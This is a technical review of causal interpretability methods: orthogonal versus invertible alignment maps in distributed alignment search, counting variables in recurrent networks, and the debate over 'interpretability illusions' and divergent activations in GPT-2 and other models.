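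Later work on the same track hasn't settled that either. Both methods in the causal-variable track of *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) extended DAS, which suggests that DAS was still the leading method. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations by local regions instead of directions that apply everywhere. It claims in one place that its method surpasses supervised methods on MCQA and RAVEL, but in another only that it is often competitive with them, which is the safer claim. *PLOT* (2026) first locates promising layers without gradient descent and then runs DAS only there, which substantially reduces the computation needed for the search. In its tests on MCQA with Gemma-2, principal components scored 0.86 and sparse autoencoder features scored 0.76.

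### When the search works

Whether a map recovers a variable seems to depend most on the layer and position searched. The equality variables are present in the first layer but mostly gone by the second. In Alpaca, the boundary checks are lost just one position to the right in the same layer. A single low score is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a variable unless the neighbouring layers and positions have also been searched.

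A subspace also has to be large enough to hold the variable but small enough to exclude other information. A subspace that is too large lowers IIA only if some of the training and test pairs involve that other information. RAVEL included questions about the language, and so found that an orthogonal map trained only to change the country also changed the language.

The evidence is mixed on whether orthogonal maps do worse when several variables share a site. In Alpaca, adding the second boundary lowered the best score only from 0.90 to 0.86. In layer 7 of BERT, entailment alone reached 0.91, but entailment and negation together reached only 0.67. The equality network, however, did better with two variables than with one. Some decline is expected because each added variable makes it harder to keep the subspaces perpendicular, but these experiments vary too many things at once to measure it.

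### What a failure shows

Wu and colleagues hold that an IIA of 100% identifies a causal structure, though perhaps not the only correct one. They don't take a low IIA as proof that the structure is missing, because the network might encode the variable in a highly non-linear way, or the researchers might not have thought of the right high-level model.

Imperfect IIA can also have more ordinary causes. The search for $V_1$ alone in the equality network probably missed an available solution. The subspace may have the wrong size. The network may also make mistakes on the task. On prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, the two-boundary model's best IIA fell to 0.71, though the pattern of scores over layers and positions stayed much the same.

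A failure is more informative when another hypothesis succeeds under the same conditions. In the price task, the midpoint model was tested on the same network, layers and positions as the boundary models, with the same training procedure, but did much worse. This is decent evidence that Alpaca doesn't encode the midpoint in a subspace perpendicular to everything else that matters at those sites. Alpaca could still encode it in a subspace that isn't perpendicular to the rest. Ruling that out would require repeating the search at the same site with an invertible matrix, which none of these experiments did.

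## Where linear maps recover variables that orthogonal maps miss

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Satchel Grant, Noah Goodman and James McClelland ran the repeat search that those experiments lack, though on much smaller networks. They searched the same recurrent networks for the same variables twice, once with an orthogonal matrix and once with an invertible one. In one kind of network, switching to the invertible matrix raised IIA for a running count from 0.37 to 0.99.

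### A counting task

The task comes from psychologists' work with people whose language has no exact number words. A network receives between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens and then a trigger token. It must then produce as many response tokens as there were demonstration tokens, followed by an end token. The Multi-Object version has three kinds of demonstration token, in random order, and a separate response token. The Single-Object version has one kind of each. The Same-Object version uses one token for both roles, so the network has to keep track of whether the trigger has appeared.

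Grant, Goodman and McClelland trained GRUs and LSTMs, two types of recurrent network that take in one token at a time and pass on a state of fixed size, usually 128 neurons here. There were five networks per condition, all with an accuracy above 99%. Two high-level models, which they write as short programs, solve the task. The Up-Down program counts up and then down again. The Up-Up program keeps two counts and stops when they are equal. For a sequence with three demonstration tokens, the variables are:

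| Point in the sequence | Count (Up-Down) | Phase (both) | Demo Count (Up-Up) | Resp Count (Up-Up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second demonstration token | 2 | demonstration | 2 | 0 |
| First response token | 2 | response | 3 | 1 |
| Third response token | 0 | response | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the base is at the first response token in this table, and the source has just received its fifth demonstration token. If Count comes from the source, the network should give five more responses before it stops. An intervention passes only if every predictable token after it is correct, so even a count that is off by one fails.

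It also means the chance score differs between variables. With the sampling described, base and source have the same Count in about 8% of pairs, so an intervention that changed nothing would score about 0.08 for Count, compared with about 0.5 for Phase.

### Scores under the two maps

Both searches tried $k = 16$ and $k = 64$ and kept the better one.

| Network and variable | Multi-Object, orthogonal | Multi-Object, linear | Same-Object, orthogonal | Same-Object, linear | Single-Object, orthogonal | Single-Object, linear |
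|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, Count | 0.946 | 0.991 | 0.370 | 0.991 | 0.908 | 0.995 |
| GRU, Phase | 0.937 | 0.988 | 0.373 | 0.992 | 0.889 | 0.991 |
| GRU, Demo Count | 0.481 | 0.917 | 0.250 | 0.974 | 0.606 | 0.984 |
| GRU, Resp Count | 0.417 | 0.922 | 0.402 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.989 |
| LSTM, Count | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.992 |
| LSTM, Phase | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.950 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
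| LSTM, Demo Count | 0.542 | 0.985 | 0.860 | 0.985 | 0.409 | 0.990 |
| LSTM, Resp Count | 0.537 | 0.986 | 0.801 | 0.970 | 0.439 | 0.991 |

For the Up-Down program, the orthogonal map does badly only in the Same-Object GRUs. In the other cases it recovers Count and Phase with an IIA of about 0.9 or more, and in the LSTMs a linear map barely improves the IIA. The Up-Down program also has a higher IIA than the Up-Up program under orthogonal maps, except in the Same-Object GRUs. All the IIAs are above 0.9 under linear maps.

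The orthogonal map's IIA of 0.373 for Phase in the Same-Object GRUs is lower than the score from leaving the state unchanged. A state of 128 neurons very likely has sixteen perpendicular directions that hardly affect the output, and swapping those would have scored about 0.5, so 0.373 understates what orthogonal maps can do. Training can miss a better map because gradient descent minimises cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, and the map with the lowest cross-entropy need not have the highest IIA.

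In the Multi-Object GRUs, IIA under an orthogonal map tends to rise with the number of neurons. Grant, Goodman and McClelland speculate that two variables are more likely to be perpendicular in a wider layer. This is plausible, because the typical cosine between random directions falls from 0.22 with 20 neurons to 0.09 with 128. But width can't be the only factor, because the Same-Object GRUs also have 128 neurons.

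In the 128-neuron Multi-Object GRUs, interventions under the orthogonal map also fail more often when the numbers are large or when base and source are far apart. The researchers point out that small numbers are more common in training for both the network and the map. A slightly misaligned map would produce the same pattern. If it moves Count 5% too far, the error is 0.1 for a difference of 2 but 0.75 for a difference of 15, which is enough to add a response. Repeating the breakdown with a linear map would help separate the two explanations.

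### Why the orthogonal map fails in the Same-Object GRUs

The paper's theoretical explanation is the familiar point that separating variables encoded in non-orthogonal subspaces requires an oblique projection. The paper gives a condition under which an orthogonal map cannot swap a variable exactly, but it doesn't report the angles needed to tell whether the Same-Object GRUs meet that condition.

The principal components suggest another possible reason. In a Multi-Object GRU, the state moves along a line as demonstration tokens arrive, jumps sideways at the trigger, and comes back along a parallel line. Its position along the line therefore tracks Count in both phases. In a Same-Object GRU, the state jumps back to the start of the parallel line and then moves in the same direction as before. How fast it moves and where it stops depend on the number of objects.

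In that plane, no fixed linear combination of the two coordinates gives Count in both phases, so the linear map must get it from the remaining, smaller components of the state. An orthogonal map that read Count from those components could change the base state only slightly, whereas a linear map can amplify the small difference and write it elsewhere in the state. The rise from 0.37 to 0.99 could therefore come as much from amplification as from slanted encodings.

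The researchers wrote a third program, Increment-Up, to describe this motion more closely. Its Progress variable rises by 1 with each demonstration token, returns to 0 at the trigger, and then climbs to 20 in equal steps. For four objects, it takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and then 5, 10, 15, 20. In the one Same-Object GRU they tested, an orthogonal map swapped Progress with an IIA of 0.58. This is still a poor fit, though it is higher than the Count score in the table, which covers a different set of networks. With a linear map, Progress reached 0.89, which is lower than the score for the Up-Down program's Count, even though that program describes the visible motion less well.

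Grant, Goodman and McClelland conclude from the linear result only that one can recover Count and Phase variables from the Same-Object GRUs' state with an invertible matrix, change them, and get predictable behaviour. They don't claim that these GRUs have distinct Count and Phase variables in the way the Multi-Object GRUs do.

### One network, two programs

With a linear map, both programs appear correct. In the Multi-Object LSTMs, replacing the orthogonal map with a linear one raises the score for Demo Count from 0.54 to 0.98 and for Resp Count from 0.54 to 0.99, in networks where Count already scores 0.99. The researchers suggest this happens because Count is the difference between Demo Count and Resp Count, and therefore a linear combination of them.

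That explains how a network with two counts could pass the test for a single Count. A network with a single Count would need more information to pass the test for two counts. For example, a sequence with five demonstration tokens and two responses has a Count of 3 in the response phase, and so does a sequence with four demonstration tokens and one response. If the state held only Count and Phase, the two activations would be identical, and no map could extract a Demo Count of 5 from one and 4 from the other. The networks' states must therefore contain some information about how many responses have already occurred.

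A trace is enough, however, even if the network never uses it. Taking Demo Count from the source should change the number of responses still due by the difference between the two Demo Counts, $D_s - D_b$. In a network that runs on a single Count, the right intervention is

$$h' = h_b + (D_s - D_b)\,u$$

where $u$ is the displacement that raises Count by one. A linear map can do this with one coordinate. Its read direction measures Count plus the trace of past responses, which add up to Demo Count, and its write direction is $u$. Moving along $u$ by one unit raises the reading by one, so the inner product is 1, as it must be. If the base has five demonstration tokens and two responses, and the source has seven demonstration tokens, the map reads a difference of 2 and raises Count from 3 to 5. That is the correct result for a network that stores Demo Count, but this network doesn't need to.

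So a high linear IIA for Demo Count shows that the information is linearly available in the state, but not that the network keeps two counts and compares them. The low orthogonal scores are better evidence on whether it does, because an orthogonal map has to write along the direction it reads from, including the part that holds the trace.

Limiting the subspace to one coordinate restores some of the contrast between programs. The linear map then gives:

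| Network and task | Count | Phase | Demo Count | Resp Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, Multi-Object | 0.944 | 0.857 | 0.758 | 0.834 |
| GRU, Same-Object | 0.680 | 0.870 | 0.507 | 0.890 |
| LSTM, Multi-Object | 0.924 | 0.955 | 0.912 | 0.949 |
| LSTM, Same-Object | 0.864 | 0.860 | 0.775 | 0.900 |

In the Multi-Object GRUs, Count again scores clearly higher than the two separate counts. In the Multi-Object LSTMs, the programs remain tied. In the Same-Object GRUs, Count drops from 0.99 to 0.68, so what the larger map found there was not a one-dimensional representation of Count.

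Grant, Goodman and McClelland also examined the coordinates that one-coordinate linear maps found in a Multi-Object LSTM with only 20 neurons. These maps reached an IIA of 0.85 for Phase and 0.83 for Count. The Count coordinate moves in nearly equal steps, one per token. This isn't independent evidence that the network counts, because a one-coordinate swap could hardly work if the steps were uneven. The Phase coordinate is more informative. It sits near −1 during the demonstration and turns positive at the trigger, but it drifts with Count during the response phase, so the map hasn't completely separated the two variables. The linear maps still do far better than picking neurons by correlation. In an LSTM of this size, swapping the two neurons that most visibly followed Count gave an IIA of 0.40.

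### How the matrix stays invertible

Gradient descent can push an unrestricted matrix towards one that has no inverse. To prevent this, the researchers build the matrix from two factors:

$$W = K\,C, \qquad K = M M^\top + 0.1\,I$$

$M$ is a matrix of freely trained numbers. $K$ is symmetric and, because of the added term, multiplies the length of every vector by at least 0.1. $C$ is diagonal, with entries $c_i = \tanh(t_i) \pm 0.1$, where $t_i$ is a trained number and the sign follows that of $\tanh(t_i)$. The size of each $c_i$ therefore stays between 0.1 and 1.1. Together the two factors can shrink a vector at most a hundredfold, so the inverse always exists. They don't limit how much an intervention can stretch a vector, because $K$ can grow without bound. The map also has a trained offset, but it cancels out of every intervention.

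The entries of $M$ start out very small, with a standard deviation of $1/d$, so $W$ is almost diagonal at first and training begins close to a swap of $k$ individual neurons.

The inverse of an orthogonal map is its transpose, which needs no arithmetic, but the inverse of the linear map here has to be computed. The paper doesn't name a routine for this. Since $K$ is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, a standard factorisation needs about $d^3/3$ arithmetic operations per training step, which is 0.7 million for $d = 128$ and 23 billion for $d = 4096$. A language model with eight billion parameters uses about 23 billion operations to process one or two tokens. Keeping a full orthogonal matrix orthogonal with the matrix exponential also takes substantial computation. Orthogonal maps have a real computational advantage when one trains only the $k$ vectors of the subspace.

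This construction does not produce every invertible matrix, and the gap matters for the comparison. For $k = 1$, the first entries of the read direction $r$ and the write direction $w$ multiply to

$$r_1 w_1 = K_{11}\,(K^{-1})_{11} \ge 1$$

because $C$ cancels and the inequality holds for every symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. An orthogonal map has $r = w = v$ with $v$ of length one, so it would need $v_1^2 \ge 1$, and that leaves only the axis of the first neuron. The AND network in the first section, for example, needs $v$ = (0.94, 0.34), where $v_1^2$ is 0.88. Its exact intervention is out of reach for this "linear" map.

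The same argument works for larger blocks. The first $k$ diagonal entries of $P$ sum to at least $k$, while those of an orthogonal projection sum to $k$ only if it swaps the first $k$ neurons themselves. If the code follows the formula, the two families in this experiment share only that intervention.

The linear class here doesn't contain the orthogonal class, so containment can't explain the higher linear scores. Those scores come from oblique projections, even in the LSTMs where an orthogonal map does equally well. Oblique maps probably reach 0.99 because many different read and write directions work in these states. A read direction can include any component along which the states don't vary, and a write direction can include any component that later steps ignore. Because of the polar decomposition, replacing $C$ with a trained orthogonal matrix would remove the restriction on the linear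 class. The experiment would then include the orthogonal search as a special case, and any gain over it would be easier to interpret.

### What the controls cover

The scores come from interventions that were not used to train the map. Holding them out is a weak safeguard in the Same-Object and Single-Object tasks. All sequences with the same number of objects are identical in these tasks, so the state depends only on how many tokens come before and after the trigger. There are 20 possible states in the demonstration phase and 210 in the response phase. With 10,000 training pairs, even the rarest state should appear about 25 times, so the test pairs are new combinations of activations that were already in the training data. Holding out interventions is a stronger safeguard in the Multi-Object task, because the order of the demonstration tokens varies.

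The networks never trained on 4, 9, 14 or 17 objects, so these numbers test whether they learned to count in general. According to the paper's sampling procedure, the maps' training did not exclude these numbers. Excluding them would show whether a linear map has found a scale for Count or has only fitted each state separately.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland followed Multi-Object GRUs through training and found that task accuracy and the orthogonal map's IIA for Count both start near zero and rise at about the same time, so an orthogonal map evidently can't produce counting in an untrained GRU. There is no matching evidence on untrained networks for the linear map, where there is more reason to worry that the map itself produces the behavior.

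The subspace sizes match, since both searches chose between 16 and 64, but the two maps don't necessarily have equal freedom at the same $k$. A larger subspace for the orthogonal map would probably not have closed the gap, at least judging by the Multi-Object networks, where its IIA changed little with $k$.

The paper's argument that a high linear score is not trivial relies on the Increment-Up program. In one Multi-Object GRU, the linear map got Progress to only 0.72, well below the score for Count. This negative result is useful because it shows that the map can't impose every program on a network. But Progress in the response phase is a ratio (responses given divided by the number of objects), so it should be hard to extract with a linear map from a state that stores plain counts. The control therefore doesn't rule out that a linear map could impose a program whose variables are linear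 combinations of the stored ones, as Up-Up's are.

### Transformers without a running count

Grant, Goodman and McClelland also trained two-layer transformers on the counting task. A transformer passes information between positions only through its attention layers, so a running count that updates at every token can advance by only one position per layer. They prove that a transformer needs at least $t$ attention layers to carry such a count through $t$ steps, so two layers are far too few to carry it through twenty objects.

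The experiments support this. An orthogonal map for Count after the first layer scored 0.11 to 0.13, barely above the 0.08 for changing nothing. In the Multi-Object task, replacing the whole activation at a response token with one from another sequence did not change the transformer's behaviour in 96% of cases. A much better fit is a program that assigns +1 to each demonstration token and −1 to each response token, then adds up all the values again at every step. Swapping a token's assigned value at the embedding layer, again with an orthogonal map, gave an IIA of 0.88 in transformers without position information. With rotary position information it was 0.80, and the paper's text gives 0.935 when irrelevant tokens in the sequence made position an unreliable guide to number.

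These transformers would have been a good test of the linear map, which the researchers applied only to recurrent networks. If swapping the entire activation has no effect, there is no running count at that site to recover. If a linear map still achieved a high IIA for Count, it could only have done so by moving the activation to a value that no ordinary input produces.

### Aligning two networks with each other

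Alignment maps can also match a network to another network instead of a program. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) trains one matrix for each of two networks so that a block of coordinates is interchangeable between them. Training covers transfers in both directions between the networks and within each network. The target is the behaviour that should follow if only one variable, such as the count, had been transferred.

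The abstract describes the matrices as invertible linear transformations, as does Grant's 2025 workshop abstract. This suggests a wider class than the method uses. The method section defines each matrix as an orthogonal matrix multiplied by one number, $a_1 Q_1$ and $a_2 Q_2$. For a base in network 1 and a source in network 2, the intervention is

$$h' = h_b + Q_1^\top D\left(\frac{a_2}{a_1}\,Q_2 h_s - Q_1 h_b\right)$$

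The ratio of the two numbers adjusts for differences in the overall size of activations between networks. Within one network the ratio is 1, and the intervention is the ordinary orthogonal one. Another version of the paper trains only the perpendicular vectors that span the block and reports results comparable to those of the full matrix. So the words "linear" and "rotation" in this work don't distinguish general maps from orthogonal ones, and the scores can't be used to compare the two.

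Grant does give a reason to keep the maps restricted. Model stitching, an older method, trains an unrestricted matrix to convert one network's activations into activations for another, and replaces the whole vector. Between Multi-Object GRUs, stitching worked almost perfectly with a matrix of rank 2, while Model Alignment Search and DAS needed about four dimensions. Grant's explanation is that a stitching matrix can use information that the source network doesn't use, and only has to find one activation that works for each outcome. This resembles the concern about Demo Count above. But stitching also replaces the whole vector and only has to work in one direction, so its higher scores can't be attributed to the lack of an orthogonality constraint alone.

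Restricting the search to orthogonal maps also makes a poor match harder to interpret. Model Alignment Search could exchange the count in a number task with the number of operations left in an arithmetic task, but not with the running total, and Grant concludes that GRUs encode these kinds of number differently. Grant draws the same conclusion about GRUs trained on different counting tasks, including Same-Object GRUs. In Same-Object GRUs, however, an orthogonal map doesn't find Count even within a single network, while a linear map scores 0.99. A poor match between a Same-Object GRU and a Multi-Object GRU may therefore mean that the two have no common count, or only that no rotation aligns their counts.

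## Interventions that produce activations the network never produces on its own

The DAS loss depends only on the network's final output, so it doesn't keep the altered activation close to those that ordinary inputs produce. A map can therefore score well by producing an unusual activation, as long as the later layers happen to turn it into the right output. Orthogonal maps can do this too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how this happens in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and call the result an interpretability illusion.

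### Joining a disconnected direction to a dormant one

The illusion needs only two orthogonal directions. One is causally disconnected, so no value along it affects the output. The other is dormant, so values along it can change the output, but natural activations all have roughly the same value there. Swapping the values along either direction alone between two inputs doesn't change the output, because the disconnected direction has no effect and the dormant one has no difference to copy. But swapping the values along the direction halfway between them can change the output.

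Take a plane whose horizontal axis is disconnected and whose vertical axis is dormant. The base is (1, 0) and the source is (−1, 0), so the horizontal axis separates the two inputs. With $v$ = (0.71, 0.71),

$$\langle v,\, h_s - h_b\rangle = -1.41, \qquad h' = (1,\,0) - 1.41\,(0.71,\,0.71) = (0,\,-1)$$

The reading comes entirely from the horizontal axis, but the intervention writes half of the difference onto the vertical axis, which is dormant. This puts the altered activation on the vertical axis at −1, a value that no natural activation has there. The intervention passes if the later layers happen to respond to that value with the output that the high-level model predicts.

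If $v$ makes an angle $\alpha$ with the disconnected axis, the movement along the dormant axis is $\cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha$ times the distance between base and source. Makelov and colleagues prove that this movement is largest at 45 degrees, where it is half the distance. The same limit follows from the fact that, under an orthogonal map, $h'$ stays on the circle whose diameter is the segment from base to source, so it can't be further from the segment than the radius. A linear map has no such limit, because it can read along $(1, 0)$ and write along $(1, c)$ for any $c$, which moves the base $c$ times the full distance along the dormant axis. An orthogonal map therefore needs a dormant direction to which the later layers are fairly sensitive, while a linear map can use one to which they are only weakly sensitive.

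A small linear network shows the complete effect. It takes a number $x$, computes the activation $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third passes the input on. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Swapping the third neuron gives the activation (1, 0, 5) and the output 5. Swapping along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives (3, 2, 1) and also outputs 5, although it leaves the third neuron unchanged. The two swaps give the same output for every pair of inputs, so no test based on this network's output can distinguish them.

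### Name positions in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object task. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and heads in later layers read it and copy the other name. The feed-forward part (MLP) of layer 8 sits between these two groups but contributes little to the task.

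The illusion is likely to occur in an MLP layer because the layer has more neurons than outputs. This one has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix $W_{out}$ maps their values to the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The null space (or kernel) of $W_{out}$, which contains the directions in neuron space that don't affect the layer's output, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions. The vectors perpendicular to the null space form the row space.

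The researchers trained two orthogonal maps with $k = 1$ for the variable "which name comes first", one on the MLP's neurons and one on the residual stream right after layer 8. The base and source sentences differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful swap made the model give the wrong name. The test sentences used a new template with new names, objects and places.

Another measure besides IIA was the fall in the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the score from which the model computes a word's probability. A fall of 0% means no change, and a fall of more than 100% means that the model on average gives the wrong name the higher logit.

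| What the intervention swaps | Fall in logit difference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| All 3,072 MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part that three name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The rest of that direction | 13.9% | 0.4% |
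| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its null-space part, even though that part can't affect anything by itself. The two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal split that the two-dimensional case predicts. If the logit difference responds roughly linearly, these figures imply that about five-sixths of the value read along the direction comes from the null space. The residual-stream direction, by contrast, keeps nearly all of its effect when only the part that the heads read remains.

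Larger subspaces gave the same pattern. With $k = 100$, the MLP map reduced the logit difference by 62% and had an IIA of 13%. The researchers then split each of the 100 vectors into its null-space and row-space parts and swapped the 200-dimensional subspace they span. This subspace contains the original one, but swapping it reduced the logit difference by only 17% and gave an IIA of 2%. After the split, activations in the null space can no longer affect what the swap writes to the row space. Splitting the vectors in the residual stream changed the results little.

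They also gave the MLP random weights, trained a direction on its neurons, swapped activations along that direction, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than swapping along the direction in the trained MLP. So a usable direction exists there whatever the MLP has learned, and it seems to depend on the MLP's place between the heads that write the position and those that read it.

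Makelov and colleagues expect the same in most MLPs that lie between two such components. The MLP receives the variable from the residual stream, and its neuron activations usually still separate the variable's values, partly within the large null space of $W_{out}$. Since $W_{out}$ has full rank, some direction in the neuron space also writes what the later component reads. They recommend searching the residual stream instead, because everything at that position must pass through it.

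### Facts in GPT2-XL

Their other experiment used 40 pairs of facts, covering eight relations, that GPT2-XL, a larger model, recalls correctly. One pair was the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained an orthogonal map with $k = 1$ on MLP neurons at the last token of the subject to change one answer to the other, for example so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" would continue with "Rome". Swapping the activation's component along the trained direction often changed the answer. Swapping only along the row-space part of that direction did not, and replacing the whole MLP activation barely changed the difference between the two answers' logits.

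Makelov and colleagues connect this to ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by adding a matrix $a b^\top$ to $W_{out}$. The edit takes the dot product of the activation with $b$ and adds that multiple of $a$ to the layer's output. Other researchers had found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with a simpler intervention, which subtracts $\langle v, h\rangle\, v$ from the activation, and found a close match in layers 20 to 35. They scored each edit on a scale where 1 means that the model gives the new answer a probability of 1. Without the null-space part of $v$, every score was below 0.001. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

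A good match required letting $v$ have any length, because the intervention was too weak when $v$ had unit length. This limit comes from the orthogonal projection. A linear map with one coordinate could reproduce the edit exactly by setting that coordinate to zero. It would read along $-b$ and write along some $w$ with $W_{out}\,w = a$. The part of $w$ in the null space of $W_{out}$ can be adjusted to make $\langle -b, w\rangle = 1$, unless $b$ lies in the row space of $W_{out}$. With that exception, an unrestricted linear search over MLP neurons can do anything a rank-one edit of $W_{out}$ can at that position. This is a good reason not to treat the search's success as evidence of where the network stores a variable.

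### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the geometry but reject the word "illusion". The weights before a layer determine the directions along which its activations vary, and the weights after it determine the null space. Those directions need not be perpendicular to the null space, so a direction that faithfully represents a variable will usually have a component in it. They argue that relying on this component doesn't make an explanation false.

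The small linear network supports this even more strongly than their own calculation does. The table compares three directions, again with base input 1 and source input 5:

| Direction | Altered activation | Output | Length of null-space part |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0, 1)$, the third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 0.89 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the illusory direction | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 0.77 |
| $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, along which activations vary | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 0.95 |

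Of the three directions, the illusory one has the smallest null-space part and the last has the largest. But only the last gives an activation the network produces on its own, so a rule that rejected directions for having a large null-space part would reject it and keep the illusory one.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test would reject the one direction everyone considers faithful, because they calculate that the third neuron keeps only 20% of its effect once its null-space part is removed. But they get 20% by leaving the remaining vector at its length of 0.45. They note in a footnote that the original code scales this vector to length 1, and they expect scaling to reduce the effect further. Scaling actually restores the full effect. Since the network has a single output, its row space is a line, and the scaled test passes every direction outside the null space, including the illusory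 one. This example is therefore not evidence for or against the test. In GPT-2 the row space has 768 dimensions, so a direction outside the null space can fail the test.

Their objections to the experiments are stronger. They consider an IIA of 4.2%, in a model that does the task with 91.6% accuracy, a failure to find anything. They also distrust the logit difference because it can fall by about half without changing the answer, as when an intervention lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. The effect in GPT-2 was larger than in that example. The average logit difference there was about 3.3, so a fall of 46.7% takes the odds from roughly 27:1 to 6:1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a lot for one component, since several components usually share a signal and three with this effect would flip the answer. Both points seem fair, but a researcher who relied on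 IIA would not have been misled.

In the experiment on facts, the swaps did change answers, but each direction was trained and tested on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction matches a trivial high-level model that always returns the source's answer, and would probably not work for any other fact. So neither experiment produced an orthogonal map that depends on a dormant direction and has high IIA on held-out pairs.

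### What remains in dispute

The two groups largely agree about where GPT-2 stores the position of the names. Wu and colleagues repeated the search, also with an orthogonal map, and found an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. That layer's attention output reached 48%, but single heads reached 0%, so the information seems to be spread over several heads.

They disagree about what an effect through a dormant direction means. Any such pair of directions can be described in a second way. In the small network, the first two neurons can be replaced by coordinates along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(-1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, with the third neuron kept. The three coordinates then contribute $x$, $-x$ and $x$ to the output, so the network has two copies of its input and one negative copy, and the "illusory" swap changes one of the real copies. Wu and colleagues regard both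 descriptions as correct abstractions, and think a complex network will generally have several correct abstractions for a simple high-level model.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the small network, because rotating its hidden layer can make the illusory direction take over the role of the third neuron. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, and they think both are meaningful units. They also find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components contains strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

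The reply doesn't discuss the random-weight experiment, which is the best evidence on this point. If a random MLP in the same place contains a direction that works at least as well, finding one in the trained MLP is little evidence of what that MLP learned. This still doesn't justify using the size of the null-space part as a criterion. No experiment can settle whether a cancelled signal belongs to the mechanism until the two sides agree on what "mechanism" includes. Sutter and colleagues, who cite both papers, describe a wider class of constructions, parasite features, in which the direction that steers the output is active on natural inputs.

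### Why swaps leave the natural activations

Even swapping the third neuron produced (1, 0, 5), an activation that no input gives. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and three colleagues, treats this as a general problem. They call an altered activation divergent if it lies outside the natural activations of its intended class. Their definition of DAS allows any invertible matrix, and their first result concerns plain coordinate swaps.

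Suppose the natural activations of a class fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Let the source be $c + u$ and the base $c + v$, where neither $u$ nor $v$ is longer than $r$. Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives

$$h' = c + (u_1,\, v_2), \qquad \|h' - c\|^2 = u_1^2 + v_2^2$$

With $u = (r, 0)$ and $v = (0, r)$, the altered activation is $1.41\,r$ from the centre, which is outside the disc. In general, coordinate swaps between members of a set always stay inside the set only if it contains every combination of the coordinate values that occur in it. If a combination is missing, one can build it by starting from one member and swapping in the other values one at a time, so at least one of these swaps must produce a point outside the set. A convex set with this property is a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

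An alignment map changes the axes of the box, which may be rotated under an orthogonal map and also slanted under a linear one. No linear map can help with the disc, since it can only turn a disc into an ellipse. In the layer that encodes $A$ and $B$ 45 degrees apart, however, the four natural activations are the corners of a parallelogram, and the exact linear swap always lands on one of them. The orthogonal swap along (1, 0) produced (0.29, 0.71), which is not one of the four. Allowing oblique projections can therefore reduce divergence as well as increase it.

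### Distances in language models

Grant and colleagues then compared altered and natural activations in language models for three methods. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the difference between two class averages to an activation. The second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. They applied both to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For the third, DAS, they reran the Alpaca price task with Boundless DAS.

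They measured the earth mover's distance (EMD), the average distance that points must travel to turn one cloud of activations into the other. The baseline was the distance between two sets of natural activations, and all three methods exceeded it. The distances can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, layers and sample sizes differed. The autoencoder distance also reflects only reconstruction error, since nobody swapped a variable there. The researchers say that divergence doesn't make a method's conclusions wrong.

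### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence from natural activations is harmless to many claims if it leaves the relevant computation unchanged. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, and this coordinate is usually 0.5 when another variable is low and 2 when it is high. Swapping a 0.5 into a base where the other variable is high creates a combination that never occurs naturally. The sign is still positive, so the output does not change, and the network depends on this coordinate in the way the researcher claims.

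Pernicious divergence gets the right output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues construct a layer with four neurons and two classes. Class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The next layer computes

$$n_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$n_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5), \qquad n_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

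and the network answers "A" if the sum of the three is positive. On natural activations, $n_3$ is always 0. Class A activates either $n_1$ or $n_2$, and class B activates nothing.

The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first activation of class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). $n_1$ and $n_2$ are then both 0, but $n_3$ is 0.5, so the network outputs "A". An output test would count this intervention as a success, even though it has the intended effect only because it activates $n_3$, a neuron that plays no part in recognising class A.

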